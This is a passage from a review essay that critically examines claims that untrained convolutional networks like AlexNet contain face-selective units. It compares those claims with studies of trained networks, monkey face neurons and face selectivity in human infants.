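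Their test was also demanding because it required the candidates as a group to respond more to faces than to every other category, including bodies and symbols, which had not been used to select them. Untrained units could fail this test and still prefer faces to most objects. Candidates from the earlier stages of the trained networks also failed it. Preferences that depend on the image set therefore occur both in untrained networks and in the earlier stages of trained ones, where units respond to simpler features.

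Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a conference abstract from May. They applied a standard brain-imaging localizer to 35 models and found robust category-selective units in all of the pretrained ones but not in untrained ones. The abstract does not state how many models were untrained or what counted as "robust".

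Their full preprint, posted in June, gives most of these details. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 36 trained models alongside the 20 untrained ones. They selected units with fLoc, then checked them on a separate public set of faces, bodies, scenes and objects. They say their findings contrast with some earlier claims about untrained models, and conclude that training is essential for category selectivity.

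This conclusion depends partly on their strict threshold. The untrained units that passed only the lenient threshold are more relevant to Baek and colleagues' finding. Dipani and Ratan Murty write that the selectivity of these units did not "consistently generalize", so some may have kept their preference, as the linear model predicts they would when the differences between classes are similar in both sets.

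The KAIST group's 2022 follow-up on household objects predates these re-tests, so it does not address them. The most direct test of the original claim would select units in Conv5 by the 2021 rule and test them on new faces and new objects from the same source, including objects with the outline and shading of a face. It would measure how many of the 250 units in a typical network still respond more strongly to the faces, and by how much.

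## Reading out faces and picturing what the units prefer

As evidence that the units do more than respond to faces, Baek and colleagues trained a classifier to detect faces from the units' responses and generated images of what the units prefer. Early versions of both analyses appeared in the group's 2020 abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*.

### The classifier test

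The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM). In its simplest form, an SVM multiplies each unit's response by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image a face if the total exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled examples finds the weights that leave the widest gap between faces and non-faces. Baek and colleagues had set aside 60 images per class during screening. They trained the SVM on 40 faces and 40 non-face images from this set and tested it on images from the remaining 20 per class. The network's own weights stayed random.

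An SVM trained to detect faces from a single face-selective unit was more accurate than one trained on shuffled responses in about 88% of pairs, while non-selective units did no better than shuffled responses. In groups of up to 465, face-selective units always outperformed the same number of non-selective ones. An SVM using all 465 face-selective units was nearly as accurate as one using all 43,264 units in the layer. An SVM trained only on centred faces could also detect faces of other sizes and in other positions and orientations.

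Baek and colleagues used separate images to select the units, train the SVM and test it, so circular selection can't explain these results. They are good evidence for claim (b), that a classifier can tell faces from other things using the units' responses, at least for images from the same localizer.

The comparison with non-selective units is much less informative, because Baek and colleagues chose those units for showing no selective response to any class. A unit that responds alike to faces, hands and chairs can't help a classifier tell them apart. A fairer control would be 465 units drawn at random from all 43,264, most of which respond somewhat differently to different classes.

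This control is still needed even though the 465 face-selective units closely match the whole layer. That match suggests that the other 42,799 units add little once the classifier has the face-selective ones, but 465 randomly chosen units might also come close. With only 80 training images, the number of examples may limit accuracy more than the number of units does.

Another of the group's results suggests that detecting faces doesn't require face-selective units. An SVM trained on units selective for hands, horns, flowers or chairs detected faces about as well as one trained on face-selective units. Baek and colleagues explain that with so few classes, units that prefer other things still respond at different levels to faces and non-faces.

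They compare this result with a well-known brain-imaging experiment by Haxby and others, which found that activity outside face-selective regions also distinguishes faces from objects. But Prince and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the brain uses all the information a classifier can extract from its activity.

### What the labels contribute

An SVM with 465 adjustable weights can separate almost any 80 training images, however an experimenter labels them. It could learn to separate flowers from everything else, or one arbitrary half of the images from the other. Only its accuracy on new images is informative, and that accuracy depends on both the network's responses and the labels.

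Baek and colleagues also relied on labels earlier, when they used 1,200 images of known classes to find the face-selective units. Even a simple rule with no trained weights, such as "call it a face if these units respond strongly on average", would therefore depend on human knowledge of which images show faces.

Baek and colleagues compare the SVM test to reservoir computing, which trains only a readout on a fixed random network. They argue that their main finding is different because the tuning of single units arises without a trained readout. This is true of the units' preferences, but they demonstrated face detection only with a trained SVM.

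### Could a classifier do it from pixels?

One could measure what the random network contributes by training the same classifier directly on the pixels, but Baek and colleagues report no such test in their main text.

A rough calculation suggests that pixels could be enough for good performance. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that images correlate by 0.03 more within classes than between them, which gives a random linear unit a typical d-prime of 0.24, and that the variation within each class is spread evenly over 100 independent directions. A classifier that compares each new image with the average of 40 training faces and the average of 40 other images would then have a d-prime of about 1.8 and be right about 82% of the time. The number of directions is invented, but the example shows how a classifier can detect faces fairly reliably from a difference that barely affects a single random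 unit.

The closest comparison is *Object recognition in primates* (Quaia and Krauzlis, 2024), which examined how well early visual areas could support face detection. The study passed images through a single layer of 7,088 fixed filters modelled on cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to edges and stripes of particular orientations. Only the linear classifier on top learned from labels. It had to separate 1,756 faces, cropped to ovals, from 1,502 images of animals, fruits, vegetables and man-made objects, including as many round shapes as the researchers could find. The two sets had nearly identical average luminance and contrast.

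Quaia and Krauzlis randomly shifted, shrank and rotated the images and placed them on various backgrounds. The classifier still exceeded 80% accuracy in realistic conditions. This suggests that detecting faces among other images doesn't require five layers of processing or any face-selective units. The filters weren't random, though, and the classifier learned from far more labelled images than the SVM did. A model with simpler, spot-shaped filters, which are closer to raw pixels, did considerably worse. It is therefore uncertain how well pixels alone would do on Baek and colleagues' images.

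A later study of untrained AlexNet did include a pixel comparison, though for a different task. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of “A Sense of Beauty”*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to vary the attractiveness of artificial faces in small steps. They looked for Conv5 units whose responses changed with attractiveness but not with the direction the face was turned. According to Petrova (2026), in *Researchers find AI spontaneously develops a sense of facial beauty without training*, a classifier using these units outperformed one using raw pixels at judging which of two faces was more attractive.

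The random layers can therefore make some differences between images easier to read out. But the "beauty" in this study also came from human judgments, because the researchers used labelled data to find the change in the generator's settings that makes a face more attractive. The non-selective units have the same problem as those in the 2021 study, because units had to be unaffected by attractiveness to count as non-selective.

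A stricter classifier test uses a task that played no part in selecting the units. In *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, van Dyck and Dobs (2025) ran such a test on a trained AlexNet. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of face-selective, body-selective or non-selective units to recognize 100 people from ten photographs each. In the middle and late layers, the face-selective units did better than both other groups. Their advantage can't come only from responding more to faces than to objects, because every image in the task showed a face. The same test on untrained units would show whether they carry any extra information about faces.

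### Reverse correlation

To picture what the units prefer, Baek and colleagues first used reverse correlation, a method from neuroscience. They showed the network 2,500 images, each with a bright or dark blurry blob at a random position, and recorded a unit's response to each one. They then multiplied each image by the response and added up the results:

preferred feature image = sum of (response × blob image)

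If a unit responds strongly to bright blobs near the top and dark blobs near the bottom, the sum is bright at the top and dark at the bottom. For a linear unit, this sum is a blurred picture of its weights. Because Conv5 units aren't linear, Baek and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times, each time adding new blobs to the image from the previous round.

They describe the resulting images for face-selective units as having a face-like configuration, and those for flower-selective units as looking like flowers. To measure the resemblance to faces, they defined a face-configuration index, the average pixel-by-pixel correlation between a preferred feature image and the 200 faces used to select the units. The index was significantly higher for face-selective units than for units selective for other classes.

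The difference is fairly small for at least one class. In the weakest comparison, the image for a face-selective unit had the higher index in only about 58% of pairs. This comparison must have been with horn-selective units, because the groups of hand, flower and chair units were much too small for such a small difference to reach the reported P value.

The way the units were selected makes their reverse-correlation images look somewhat like faces. Selection favours weights that follow the difference between the average face and the average of the other images, and reverse correlation makes these weights visible. Suppose a unit has 100 independent random weights and its preference for faces is three standard deviations above zero. Its weights will have a correlation of only about 0.29 with this difference and look mostly like noise. But the average weights of 465 such units will have a correlation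 of about 0.99 with it, because the noise cancels out. The same would happen with random weights applied directly to pixels, without a network.

Baek and colleagues note that the index for face-selective units is higher than the average correlation between two face images, which is close to zero. They conclude that the preferred images resemble an average or prototype face rather than particular faces. This is probably right, but we would expect it just from how the units were selected. If two faces have an average correlation of 0.01, a perfect copy of the average face would have a correlation of √0.01, or 0.1, with individual faces, ten times as high.

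Using the same 200 faces to select the units and to calculate the index makes the resemblance even less surprising. A better test would calculate the index with new faces and compare it with the index for random pixel filters selected by the same rule. Only a higher score for the Conv5 units would indicate that the network adds something.

It is also unclear how well these images capture the units' preferences. When responses were compared in pairs, the units responded more to a reverse-correlation image than to a real face in about 58% of pairs, but more than to a non-face image in only about 54%. We would expect the second number to be higher than the first, since the units respond less to non-faces than to faces. The method may have worked well for some units and poorly for others.

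### Images from a trained generator

The second method, X-Dream, produced images that activated the units much more strongly. It uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search starts with 50 random lists. After each round, the program keeps the five whose pictures activate the unit most, then recombines and slightly mutates the lists to make 45 new ones. After 100 rounds, responses to the generated images exceeded those to real faces in about 88% of pairs.

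The generator had been trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of animals and people. So although the AlexNet being tested had random weights, a trained network made the pictures. If a random unit prefers two dark spots above a bright patch, reverse correlation would show that pattern, but the generator may well turn the spots into something like eyes and surround them with fur or skin.

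Baek and colleagues also applied X-Dream to units selective for other classes, which provides a partial control. The face-configuration index was again higher for the face-selective units, but in the weakest comparison it was higher in only about 62% of pairs. This result supports a difference between the groups of units, but it doesn't show how much of the visible "face" comes from the generator.

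Untrained networks can also produce recognizable images. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft used random convolutional networks for several visualization tasks, including reconstructing a picture from a network's responses. A random network can preserve much of the information in an image even if none of its units represents what the image shows.

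Even in trained networks, preferred images are a poor guide to what single units detect. Gale and colleagues generated 100 images for each of several thousand units in trained AlexNet and asked people whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of people said yes for only 4.3% of Conv5 channels. People described the images for one of these channels as dogs, but the class it responded to most strongly on average was computer monitors.

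### Monkey face neurons and the word "detector"

In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used X-Dream on neurons in monkeys. They counted a neuron as face-selective if its response to faces, above its background activity, was more than about three times its response to other objects. X-Dream evolved images that drove these neurons as strongly as photographs of faces did. The researchers then asked people whether the images contained a face, and had them rate how face-like each image was from 1 to 5.

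| Images | People who saw a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The faces redrawn by the generator were recognizable, so its limits don't explain why the evolved images scored low. Bardon and colleagues concluded that face neurons respond to visual features common in faces, not to the concept of a face. They caution that they compared monkey neurons with human judgments, and that a population of neurons might represent the concept even if single neurons don't.

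The table also supports the concern about the generator. People saw a face in 11% of the images evolved for neurons that did not prefer faces, but in only 1% of the object photographs, excluding pictures of dogs. The generator, or people's tendency to see faces in ambiguous shapes, may account for some of the resemblance to faces. Having people rate the preferred images from random networks, without knowing which unit each image came from, would therefore be a useful check.

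Monkey face neurons also respond strongly to images that people don't see as faces, so a random unit shouldn't be dismissed just because it does the same. A definition that requires a unit to respond only to faces would exclude some of the best-known face cells in neuroscience. But failing that definition doesn't make random units equivalent to monkey neurons. Bardon and colleagues found that the face neurons' responses to natural images rose with how face-like people found the images (an average correlation of 0.44), and that this relationship was stronger in more face-selective neurons, even when the images were all of non-face objects. A comparable test of untrained units would show whether their preferences are similarly graded.

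Gale and colleagues had a similar problem defining selective units in trained networks. Of the 60 images that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, but these were only about 5% of the set's 1,241 monarch images. With a threshold low enough to catch most of the monarchs, about 99% of the unit's responses were to images of other things.

They regard the exact standard for an "object detector" as partly a matter of terminology. Under one moderate standard they describe, a unit should respond strongly to most images of its category, and more often to that category than to others. A random unit that barely passes the 2021 selection rule could meet this standard if we compare percentages, because it would respond to about 57% of faces and 43% of other images. In the localizer, however, that amounts to 114 of 200 faces and 430 of 1,000 other images, so most of its responses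 would be to images that aren't faces.

### What lesions add

Switching a unit off can show whether a network uses it, which the unit's selectivity and preferred image cannot. Early lesion studies of trained networks seemed to disagree about the importance of selective units. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing such units improved classification. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit selective for beds in a network that recognizes 365 kinds of place. Removing the unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4% but greatly damaged recognition of places with beds, so overall accuracy can hide a loss specific to one category.

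Prince and colleagues looked for specific losses of this kind in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. They added a linear readout, trained it to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and then silenced all the face-selective units across seven layers without retraining anything. Before the lesion, the correct class was among the readout's top five predictions for 61.5% of images on average. The lesion reduced this measure by an average of 53.2 percentage points for the ten most affected classes. Silencing the scene-selective units raised it by 2.4 points for the same ten classes. They used half of the test images to identify the affected classes and the other half to measure the loss, so selection doesn't explain the size of the effect.

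Silencing selective units tended to reduce accuracy most for the classes that normally activated those units most strongly, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and change in accuracy. A control that silenced the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer produced no meaningful differences between classes.

The readout learned from labels, as Baek and colleagues' SVM did, but here it is harder to attribute the result to the labels. The readout could use all the units in its input layer, and its training didn't identify which ones were face-selective, yet it came to depend on those units for some classes and not for others. ImageNet has no class for faces, however, and the most affected classes included several dog breeds and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The units matter to the trained network, but "human face detector"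 may be too narrow a description of them.

None of the studies of untrained networks described so far reports an equivalent experiment, and Prince and colleagues report lesions only in trained networks. It would be straightforward to train a readout on all the Conv5 units of a random network, silence the 250 or so face-selective ones, and compare the drop in face detection with the drop from silencing 250 randomly chosen units or 250 horn-selective ones.

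The loss would probably be small. Suppose the face-selective units have a d-prime of 0.5 between faces and other images, the layer as a whole has a typical d-prime of 0.25, and the units vary independently. If the readout weights each unit by its d-prime, the 250 face-selective units would supply only about 2% of the signal that separates faces from other images. Baek and colleagues found that units selective for other classes could replace them, which also suggests a small loss. A much larger loss would be the best evidence so far that these units have a special role in an untrained network.

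In another experiment, which needs no readout, Prince and colleagues silenced face-selective units in the first five layers of the trained network and found that responses to faces in the sixth layer fell sharply compared with responses to other categories. In a random network, the drop would probably be much smaller, because face-selective units supply so few of the next layer's inputs.

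## What training and visual experience change

Baek and colleagues expect visual experience to refine the face preferences of a random network. If so, most units that prefer faces after training should have preferred them before, but less strongly. Training might instead create face-selective units wherever they are useful, whatever those units preferred at the start. Either process could produce the same number of face-selective units and the same average selectivity, so telling them apart requires following individual units through training.

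### Three sets of training images

Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three sets of images. For the first, they looked through ImageNet and picked 500 classes without recognizable faces. The second was ordinary ImageNet, which includes photographs of people but has no "face" label among its 1,000 classes. The third was the same plus a labelled face class. After 90 passes through the images, they compared the face-selective units with those in untrained networks. The averages in the table assume that each total covers the ten networks of that kind that they counted.

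| Training images | Face-selective units | Average per network | FSI compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | 427 | – |
| ImageNet without faces | 2,452 | 245 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3,561 | 356 | Lower |
| ImageNet plus a face class | 3,585 | 359 | Higher |

Baek and colleagues found that all three kinds of trained network had significantly fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones. Selectivity rose only in the networks trained with an added face class. An SVM using the face-selective units also detected faces better after training in those networks, but worse in the networks trained without faces. They conclude that training can sharpen or weaken the tuning depending on the images, and compare the decline without faces to findings in monkeys raised without seeing faces.

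The result for ordinary ImageNet fits this account poorly. Going by the reported effect sizes, an untrained unit had a higher face-selectivity index than a unit trained without faces in about 84% of pairs, and a higher index than a unit trained on ordinary ImageNet in about 91%. Incidental faces in the training photographs therefore did not obviously preserve selectivity. The third training set differed from ordinary ImageNet by including a label for faces, so the network was trained directly to distinguish them from 1,000 other classes, whereas a young animal sees many faces without such a label.

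The third set also differed in where its faces came from. Baek and colleagues added face images "used in the current study", but do not specify in their main text whether they excluded the faces used to measure selectivity. If the two sets overlapped, part of the increase could come from learning those pictures. Even without overlap, the added faces may have shared the layout and cloudy backgrounds of the test faces. Adding faces from an unrelated collection and testing on the localizer would avoid both problems.

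The increase is also the smallest of the three changes. Its effect size means that the trained unit had the higher index in 63% of pairs, but with more than 3,500 units in each group, a difference that large would give a P value far below 10⁻⁵⁰, not the reported 0.0012. Either the test used many fewer observations than the listed units, or the trained units had the higher index in only about 52% of pairs. The figures for the two declines have the same problem, so the direction of all three changes is more certain than their size.

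Removing faces also halved the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, which may itself change the units a network develops. Training another network on 500 classes that include faces would show how much of the decline is due to having fewer classes.

### Following the same units

Baek and colleagues suggest that training on faces sharpens the strongly tuned units and prunes the weakly tuned ones, which would explain why selectivity rose while the number of face-selective units fell from 427 to 359. But they do not report following any unit through training in their main text, so anywhere from none to all of the 359 could be among the original units. If the 359 were drawn from Conv5's 43,264 units regardless of their earlier preferences, only about four of the original 427 would be among them. An overlap far above four would be good evidence that the initial preferences matter, and checking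 it would require only a list of the face-selective units before and after training.

Pruning can also raise the average index without any sharpening, because the average goes up if the weakest units stop passing the test and the others stay the same. With the other two training sets, the number of units and their selectivity both fell, which pruning of weak units can't explain.

Training also cannot easily refine one Conv5 unit at a time, because any adjustment that strengthens one unit's preference for faces changes the 168 other units that share its filter, most of which are not face-selective.

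The training settings leave almost nothing of the original weights in any case. AlexNet's training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Ignoring what learning adds, the fraction of an initial weight left after t steps is about:

fraction left = exp(−ηλt / (1 − m))

Here η is the learning rate (0.01 for the first 30 passes), λ is the weight decay (0.0005), and m is the momentum (0.9), which carries part of each adjustment over into later steps. One pass through ImageNet in batches of 128 takes about 9,400 steps and leaves about 63% of an initial weight, and 30 passes leave less than a millionth. A unit that prefers faces at the end of training therefore does so because of weights learned during training.

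A unit's initial preference for faces could still influence how training changes its weights. When a rectified unit outputs zero for an image, that image doesn't adjust the unit's filter, so images of faces may adjust a filter more if it already responds to faces. In that case, the random preferences would give some filters an advantage early in training, which is a weaker role than providing a template that training refines.

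Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) followed individual units in this way for number in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*. They started with a network trained to recognize objects and then trained it to name the number of dots in a picture, from one to nine. Its four layers model areas of the visual system, ending with the intraparietal sulcus, which is involved in processing number. Some units already responded selectively to a particular number before the number training.

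Few number-selective units kept their preferred number after training. The share that did was 14.5%, 17.2%, 6.1% and 2.9% in the four layers, from first to last. In the last layer, 80% of the selective units lost their selectivity and 17% switched to another number. About 15% of the units that stayed selective in that layer kept their original number, close to the 11% we would expect if training had reassigned the nine numbers at random.

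Accuracy was also essentially the same as the full network's, at 99.7%, when Mistry and colleagues disconnected the units that kept their preference from the output. This is weaker evidence against refinement than the turnover, because the surviving units made up only 0.2% of the last layer, or about 50 of some 25,000, and removing any 50 units might have made no difference. The turnover, however, was observed for number preferences rather than face preferences, and in a network that had already learned to recognize objects. Face preferences in a random network could be more stable, but that would need to be tested.

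### Why training strengthened selectivity in other networks

Prince and colleagues found more selective units, and stronger preferences, in a trained AlexNet than in an untrained one. Their main network learned from ImageNet without labels or any other signal identifying faces. Each training step adjusted the weights so that two altered versions of the same photograph gave similar outputs, while keeping the numbers in the output as independent of one another as possible.

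The absence of labels probably doesn't explain the conflict with Baek and colleagues, because Prince and colleagues also found category-selective units in an AlexNet trained on the ordinary 1,000 ImageNet labels. A lenient criterion doesn't easily explain it either. Prince and colleagues used the more lenient test, which should have counted more of the untrained network's weak preferences as selective, yet that network had fewer selective units. The choice of criterion can still affect the comparison in less predictable ways, because Lado and Dobs found that different measures rank an untrained network's units less consistently than a trained network's.

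The choice of layer is a more likely cause of the difference between the two studies' results. Baek and colleagues examined Conv5, while the clearest figures from Prince and colleagues come from the first fully connected layer. In the trained network, the share of selective units and the strength of their preferences increased with depth. The mirror-symmetric responses to faces that Farzmahdi and colleagues measured also became strong only at the first fully connected layer. Training may therefore increase face selectivity only a little in Conv5 and much more in the next layer.

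Differences in the images and in how units were counted could also contribute. A filter that training has adapted to animals might separate faces well from Prince and colleagues' scenes but poorly from Baek and colleagues' images of hands. The share that Prince and colleagues report also combines four categories, so the number of face-selective units could have changed differently from the total. Testing the same networks before and after training, with both image sets and in both layers, would answer most of these questions.

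So far, the evidence favours the view that ordinary training strengthens face selectivity, at least in later layers. The comparisons by Dipani and Ratan Murty and by Janini and Cichy support this view. The exception is the decline in selectivity that Baek and colleagues report for ordinary ImageNet.

The number of selective units is a poor measure of what training does. Baek and colleagues found almost the same number after training with and without the labelled face class, although selectivity differed. A student thesis, *Exploring the Learning of Face Selective Units in Deep Neural Networks*, reports a similar pattern in four networks whose training gave different weight to a face category. As that weight increased, accuracy on faces improved, but the number of units significantly active for faces stayed the same. For number-sensitive units, however, *An emergentist perspective on the origin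 of number sense* describes an increase from 23 in the initial network to 62 after training without labels.

The training task also affects which features a network uses to recognize a face. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained five networks with the same architecture on different combinations of face and object tasks, then showed them objects in which people see illusory faces. Only the network trained both to identify people and to categorize objects relied on face-like features such as eyes when it classified these objects as faces.

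### Training without human faces

Some face selectivity can develop in a network trained only on images of other things. For *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu and colleagues used face-detection software and two human raters to remove every ImageNet picture showing a human or other primate face, including drawings and cartoons. They then dropped the classes with too few pictures left. This left 662,619 of about 1.28 million images and 736 of 1,000 classes. AlexNet trained on this set had the two weakly face-selective channels described earlier, while the ordinary network had four that were more selective.

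Xu and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' Conv5 responses to test how well they supported face tasks. One classifier sorted pictures into faces and 204 kinds of object. It recognized 86.5% of faces using the network trained without them and 93.9% using the ordinary network. Another classifier distinguished between 133 people, and the network trained without faces gave slightly better results, with 69.3% correct against 65.9%. Features learned from other objects are therefore good enough for both tasks, although the classifiers were trained on labelled faces.

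Xu and colleagues argue that face selectivity can come from experience with other objects, because a network has no inborn bias towards faces. Baek and colleagues' result challenges that premise. If a random network already has units that respond more to faces, the two weakly selective channels might be partly due to the architecture rather than to what the network learned from objects. Xu and colleagues do not report testing an untrained network, so it is unclear how many channels would meet their criterion before training.

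The network also had some experience with animal faces, because the screening targeted only humans and other primates. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs and cats, which also have two eyes above a nose and mouth. Prince and colleagues found that silencing the face-selective units of a trained network greatly impaired its recognition of several dog breeds, which suggests that this experience matters.

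Face experience changed both the strength and the pattern of the selective channels' responses. The two most selective channels responded more to upright than to inverted faces in the ordinary network, but showed no significant difference in the network trained without faces. That network's response patterns for faces were also more similar to its patterns for bowling pins, a class absent from the training of both networks. Training with faces therefore made faces more distinct from objects.

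The results for the ordinary network appear to conflict with the finding by Baek and colleagues that ordinary ImageNet training lowers selectivity, but the two studies measured selectivity differently. Xu and colleagues used a ratio of responses, and Baek and colleagues used d-prime. For example, an untrained unit might have an average response of 10.5 to faces and 10 to other images, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. After training, it might respond with a strength of 1 to 20% of faces and 4% of other images, and not at all to the rest. The ratio would rise from 1.05 to 5, but d-prime would be about 0.5 in both cases. Training that makes responses rarer can therefore increase the ratio while leaving d-prime unchanged or even lowering it.

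### Varying the amount of face experience

Turning a picture upside down impairs people's recognition of faces more than their recognition of most objects. This inversion effect shows more clearly what experience adds. In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether the effect depends on architecture or on training. They used AlexNet and the deeper VGG-16, each in one version trained to identify people and another trained to recognize objects. They then retrained the last layer of each network to recognize 30 people and 30 cups.

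In both architectures, only the network trained on people had a larger drop in accuracy for inverted faces than for inverted cups. The deeper network trained on people classified 83% of inverted faces as cups, while AlexNet trained on objects still classified 99.7% of them as faces of some kind. This inversion effect concerns the accuracy of identification, whereas the one in Xu and colleagues' ordinary AlexNet concerned the strength of a response.

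Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied the amount of experience. They trained 1,224 networks with the VGG-16 architecture on photographs of White adults, using 2 to 1,000 people and 1 to 300 photographs of each. They then tested how well each network could tell whether two new photographs showed the same person. They scored the networks by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network rates a pair showing one person as more similar than a pair showing two people, so guessing gives 0.5.

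The table shows how much higher the AUC was for upright White adult faces than for each kind of comparison face. These were Asian faces for the other-race effect, infant faces for the other-age effect, and the same White adult faces upside down for the inversion effect.

| Training photographs | Other-race effect | Other-age effect | Inversion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
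| 10–99 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| 100–999 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.180 |

All three effects grew with experience, mainly because the networks improved at matching upright White adult faces. Performance on inverted faces stayed low. Guy and colleagues found no clear difference between networks trained on 10,000 photographs of 50 people and networks trained on the same number of photographs of 1,000 people.

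Guy and colleagues' main text includes no untrained network, but the networks in the first row come close, having trained on only a handful of photographs. None of the three effects was significant in them. This is evidence that the architecture alone doesn't produce these signs of face expertise. It doesn't conflict directly with Baek and colleagues' finding that random units respond less to inverted faces, because Guy and colleagues measured how networks matched individuals, not the preferences of single units. They also didn't select units by their response to upright faces.

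The study shows that experience is enough to produce the effects in these networks, but it does not rule out a contribution from random preferences. To test for one, researchers could identify the face-selective units before training, redraw their filters' random weights until few such units remain, and then train the altered network on the same photographs. If the random preferences are a useful starting point, the altered network should learn more slowly than the original.

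Evidence from humans also points to experience. Guy and colleagues cite studies in which people of Asian descent, adopted at a young age by European families, recognized White faces at least as well as Asian ones. But they also note that the networks learned from labelled still photographs, while children learn from moving faces, voices and social contact, and may have inborn biases that the networks lack.

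### Monkeys without faces and people without sight

Raising animals without letting them see faces is the closest biological equivalent of removing faces from a training set. Xu and colleagues summarize two studies that did this with monkeys. In the first, by Sugita, the monkeys could still tell faces from objects and one face from another. In the second, Arcaro and colleagues found that the monkeys had a weaker tendency to look at faces. They found no normal face-selective regions by the standard criterion, but the area where these regions usually develop showed weak and variable preferences for faces.

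We would expect roughly these weak, variable preferences from random wiring, but also from a visual system that has learned from everything except faces, like the AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained. The monkeys' brains were not untrained, because they had seen plenty of other objects. The studies do show that normal face regions require more than the preferences present without face experience.

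Baek and colleagues cite a parallel in infant monkeys, studied by Livingstone and others, whose broad tuning to faces at one month became robust only after about a year. This resembles refinement of a region. Like the network experiment, it doesn't show whether the same cells prefer faces at both ages, since a region can stay in the same place while its cells change their tuning.

The random-wiring account doesn't easily explain the face-selective regions of people blind from birth. Random filters in AlexNet prefer faces because of how light and dark are arranged in a picture, but people who have never seen can respond to faces only through touch, sound or some other nonvisual route. The finding supports an inborn role for the region, perhaps through its connections to other parts of the brain, but it doesn't directly support the idea that random visual filters create the preference.

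### Human infants

Recent brain imaging has found face-selective responses in younger infants than earlier studies had. In *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026), 46 infants between about two and six months old watched six pictures per second while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Every sixth picture showed a face, so a brain that responds differently to faces produces a signal once per second, whereas a response common to all pictures repeats six times per second.

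Rekow and colleagues showed infants an established set of pictures and a new set with larger, brighter objects on smoother backgrounds. The older half had a face-selective response to both sets, but the younger half, who were 100 days old on average, had one only to the new set. The researchers conclude that earlier studies may have underestimated young infants because the pictures were too hard for them to see. In infants, as in artificial units, the choice of images can determine whether face selectivity appears.

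The new pictures showed clearer faces on plainer backgrounds, which could also make simple visual differences more noticeable. Rekow and colleagues checked for this by scrambling the pictures, which removed the face-selective response, but they did this only in adults. An infant with poor eyesight might respond to an oval with dark patches that an adult easily tells apart from a face. Even the youngest infants in the study were 57 days old and had already seen many faces.

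In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used fMRI to scan awake infants as they looked at pictures from 12 categories of animals and objects, and obtained usable data from 101 two-month-olds. The researchers left out faces because people may have specialized mechanisms for them. In the ventral visual cortex, which includes the areas that respond to faces and objects in adults, pictures from the same category already produced more similar patterns of activity than pictures from different categories.

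The distinction between animate and inanimate things was present at two months and much stronger by nine. With size, elongation, colour and compactness accounted for, its correlation with the brain patterns rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine, compared with 0.66 in adults. O'Doherty and colleagues also found that categories emerged later in a neighbouring object-selective region on the side of the brain, so development didn't simply proceed from lower to higher areas.

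Early structure for many categories agrees with the random-network finding that faces are not the only class with selective units. But it is equally compatible with fast learning, since a two-month-old has had weeks of visual experience. The researchers also accounted for four visual properties, but not for the arrangement of light and dark, which random filters respond to. Scanning infants within days of birth would narrow down the role of learning, although even newborns have usually seen some faces.

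Later development looks more like refinement, at least for whole regions. According to *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions*, the fusiform face area appears to respond selectively to faces by two months, and age has no visible effect up to nine months. Its selectivity then increases during childhood, mainly because its responses to other categories weaken. Random initialization does not explain this change, but training could produce it by reducing a region's response to things it does not help recognize.

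Newborns' behaviour is harder to explain by random wiring. Guy and colleagues cite evidence that infants prefer to look at upright faces over inverted ones shortly after birth. In a random network, turning every filter upside down gives another equally likely random network, so units that prefer inverted faces should be as common as units that prefer upright ones. Even if random wiring could supply both kinds of cell in a brain, something else would have to connect the cells that prefer upright faces to eye movements that bring those faces into view.

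### Why face areas share a location

Face areas also develop in much the same place across people and across monkeys, which Baek and colleagues acknowledge is hard to explain by random wiring. AlexNet's channels have no physical arrangement, and few of their units are face-selective. Random wiring would essentially never gather such rare cells into a patch made up almost entirely of them, like the one in macaques, and would be even less likely to put that patch in the same place in every animal.

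Baek and colleagues suggest that genetic control may explain why face areas form in similar places across people. Early maps of the visual field could also explain this, and the researchers mention evidence for rough maps of this kind in higher visual areas. If infants look straight at faces, faces will repeatedly activate the part of each map that represents the centre of gaze. Because all infants share the map and this habit, learning could then produce face areas in similar places without a genetic plan for faces.

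*The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* tested infants between two and nine months old with videos of scenes, objects and faces, and found scene-selective responses before the infants could move around on their own. If both scene and face areas have a consistent location so early, an account of face selectivity should also explain how responses to different categories come to occupy different parts of the cortex. Random weights can produce cells with many different preferences, but the layout has to come from genes, experience, or an earlier map shaped by both.

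## Random networks as controls in other research

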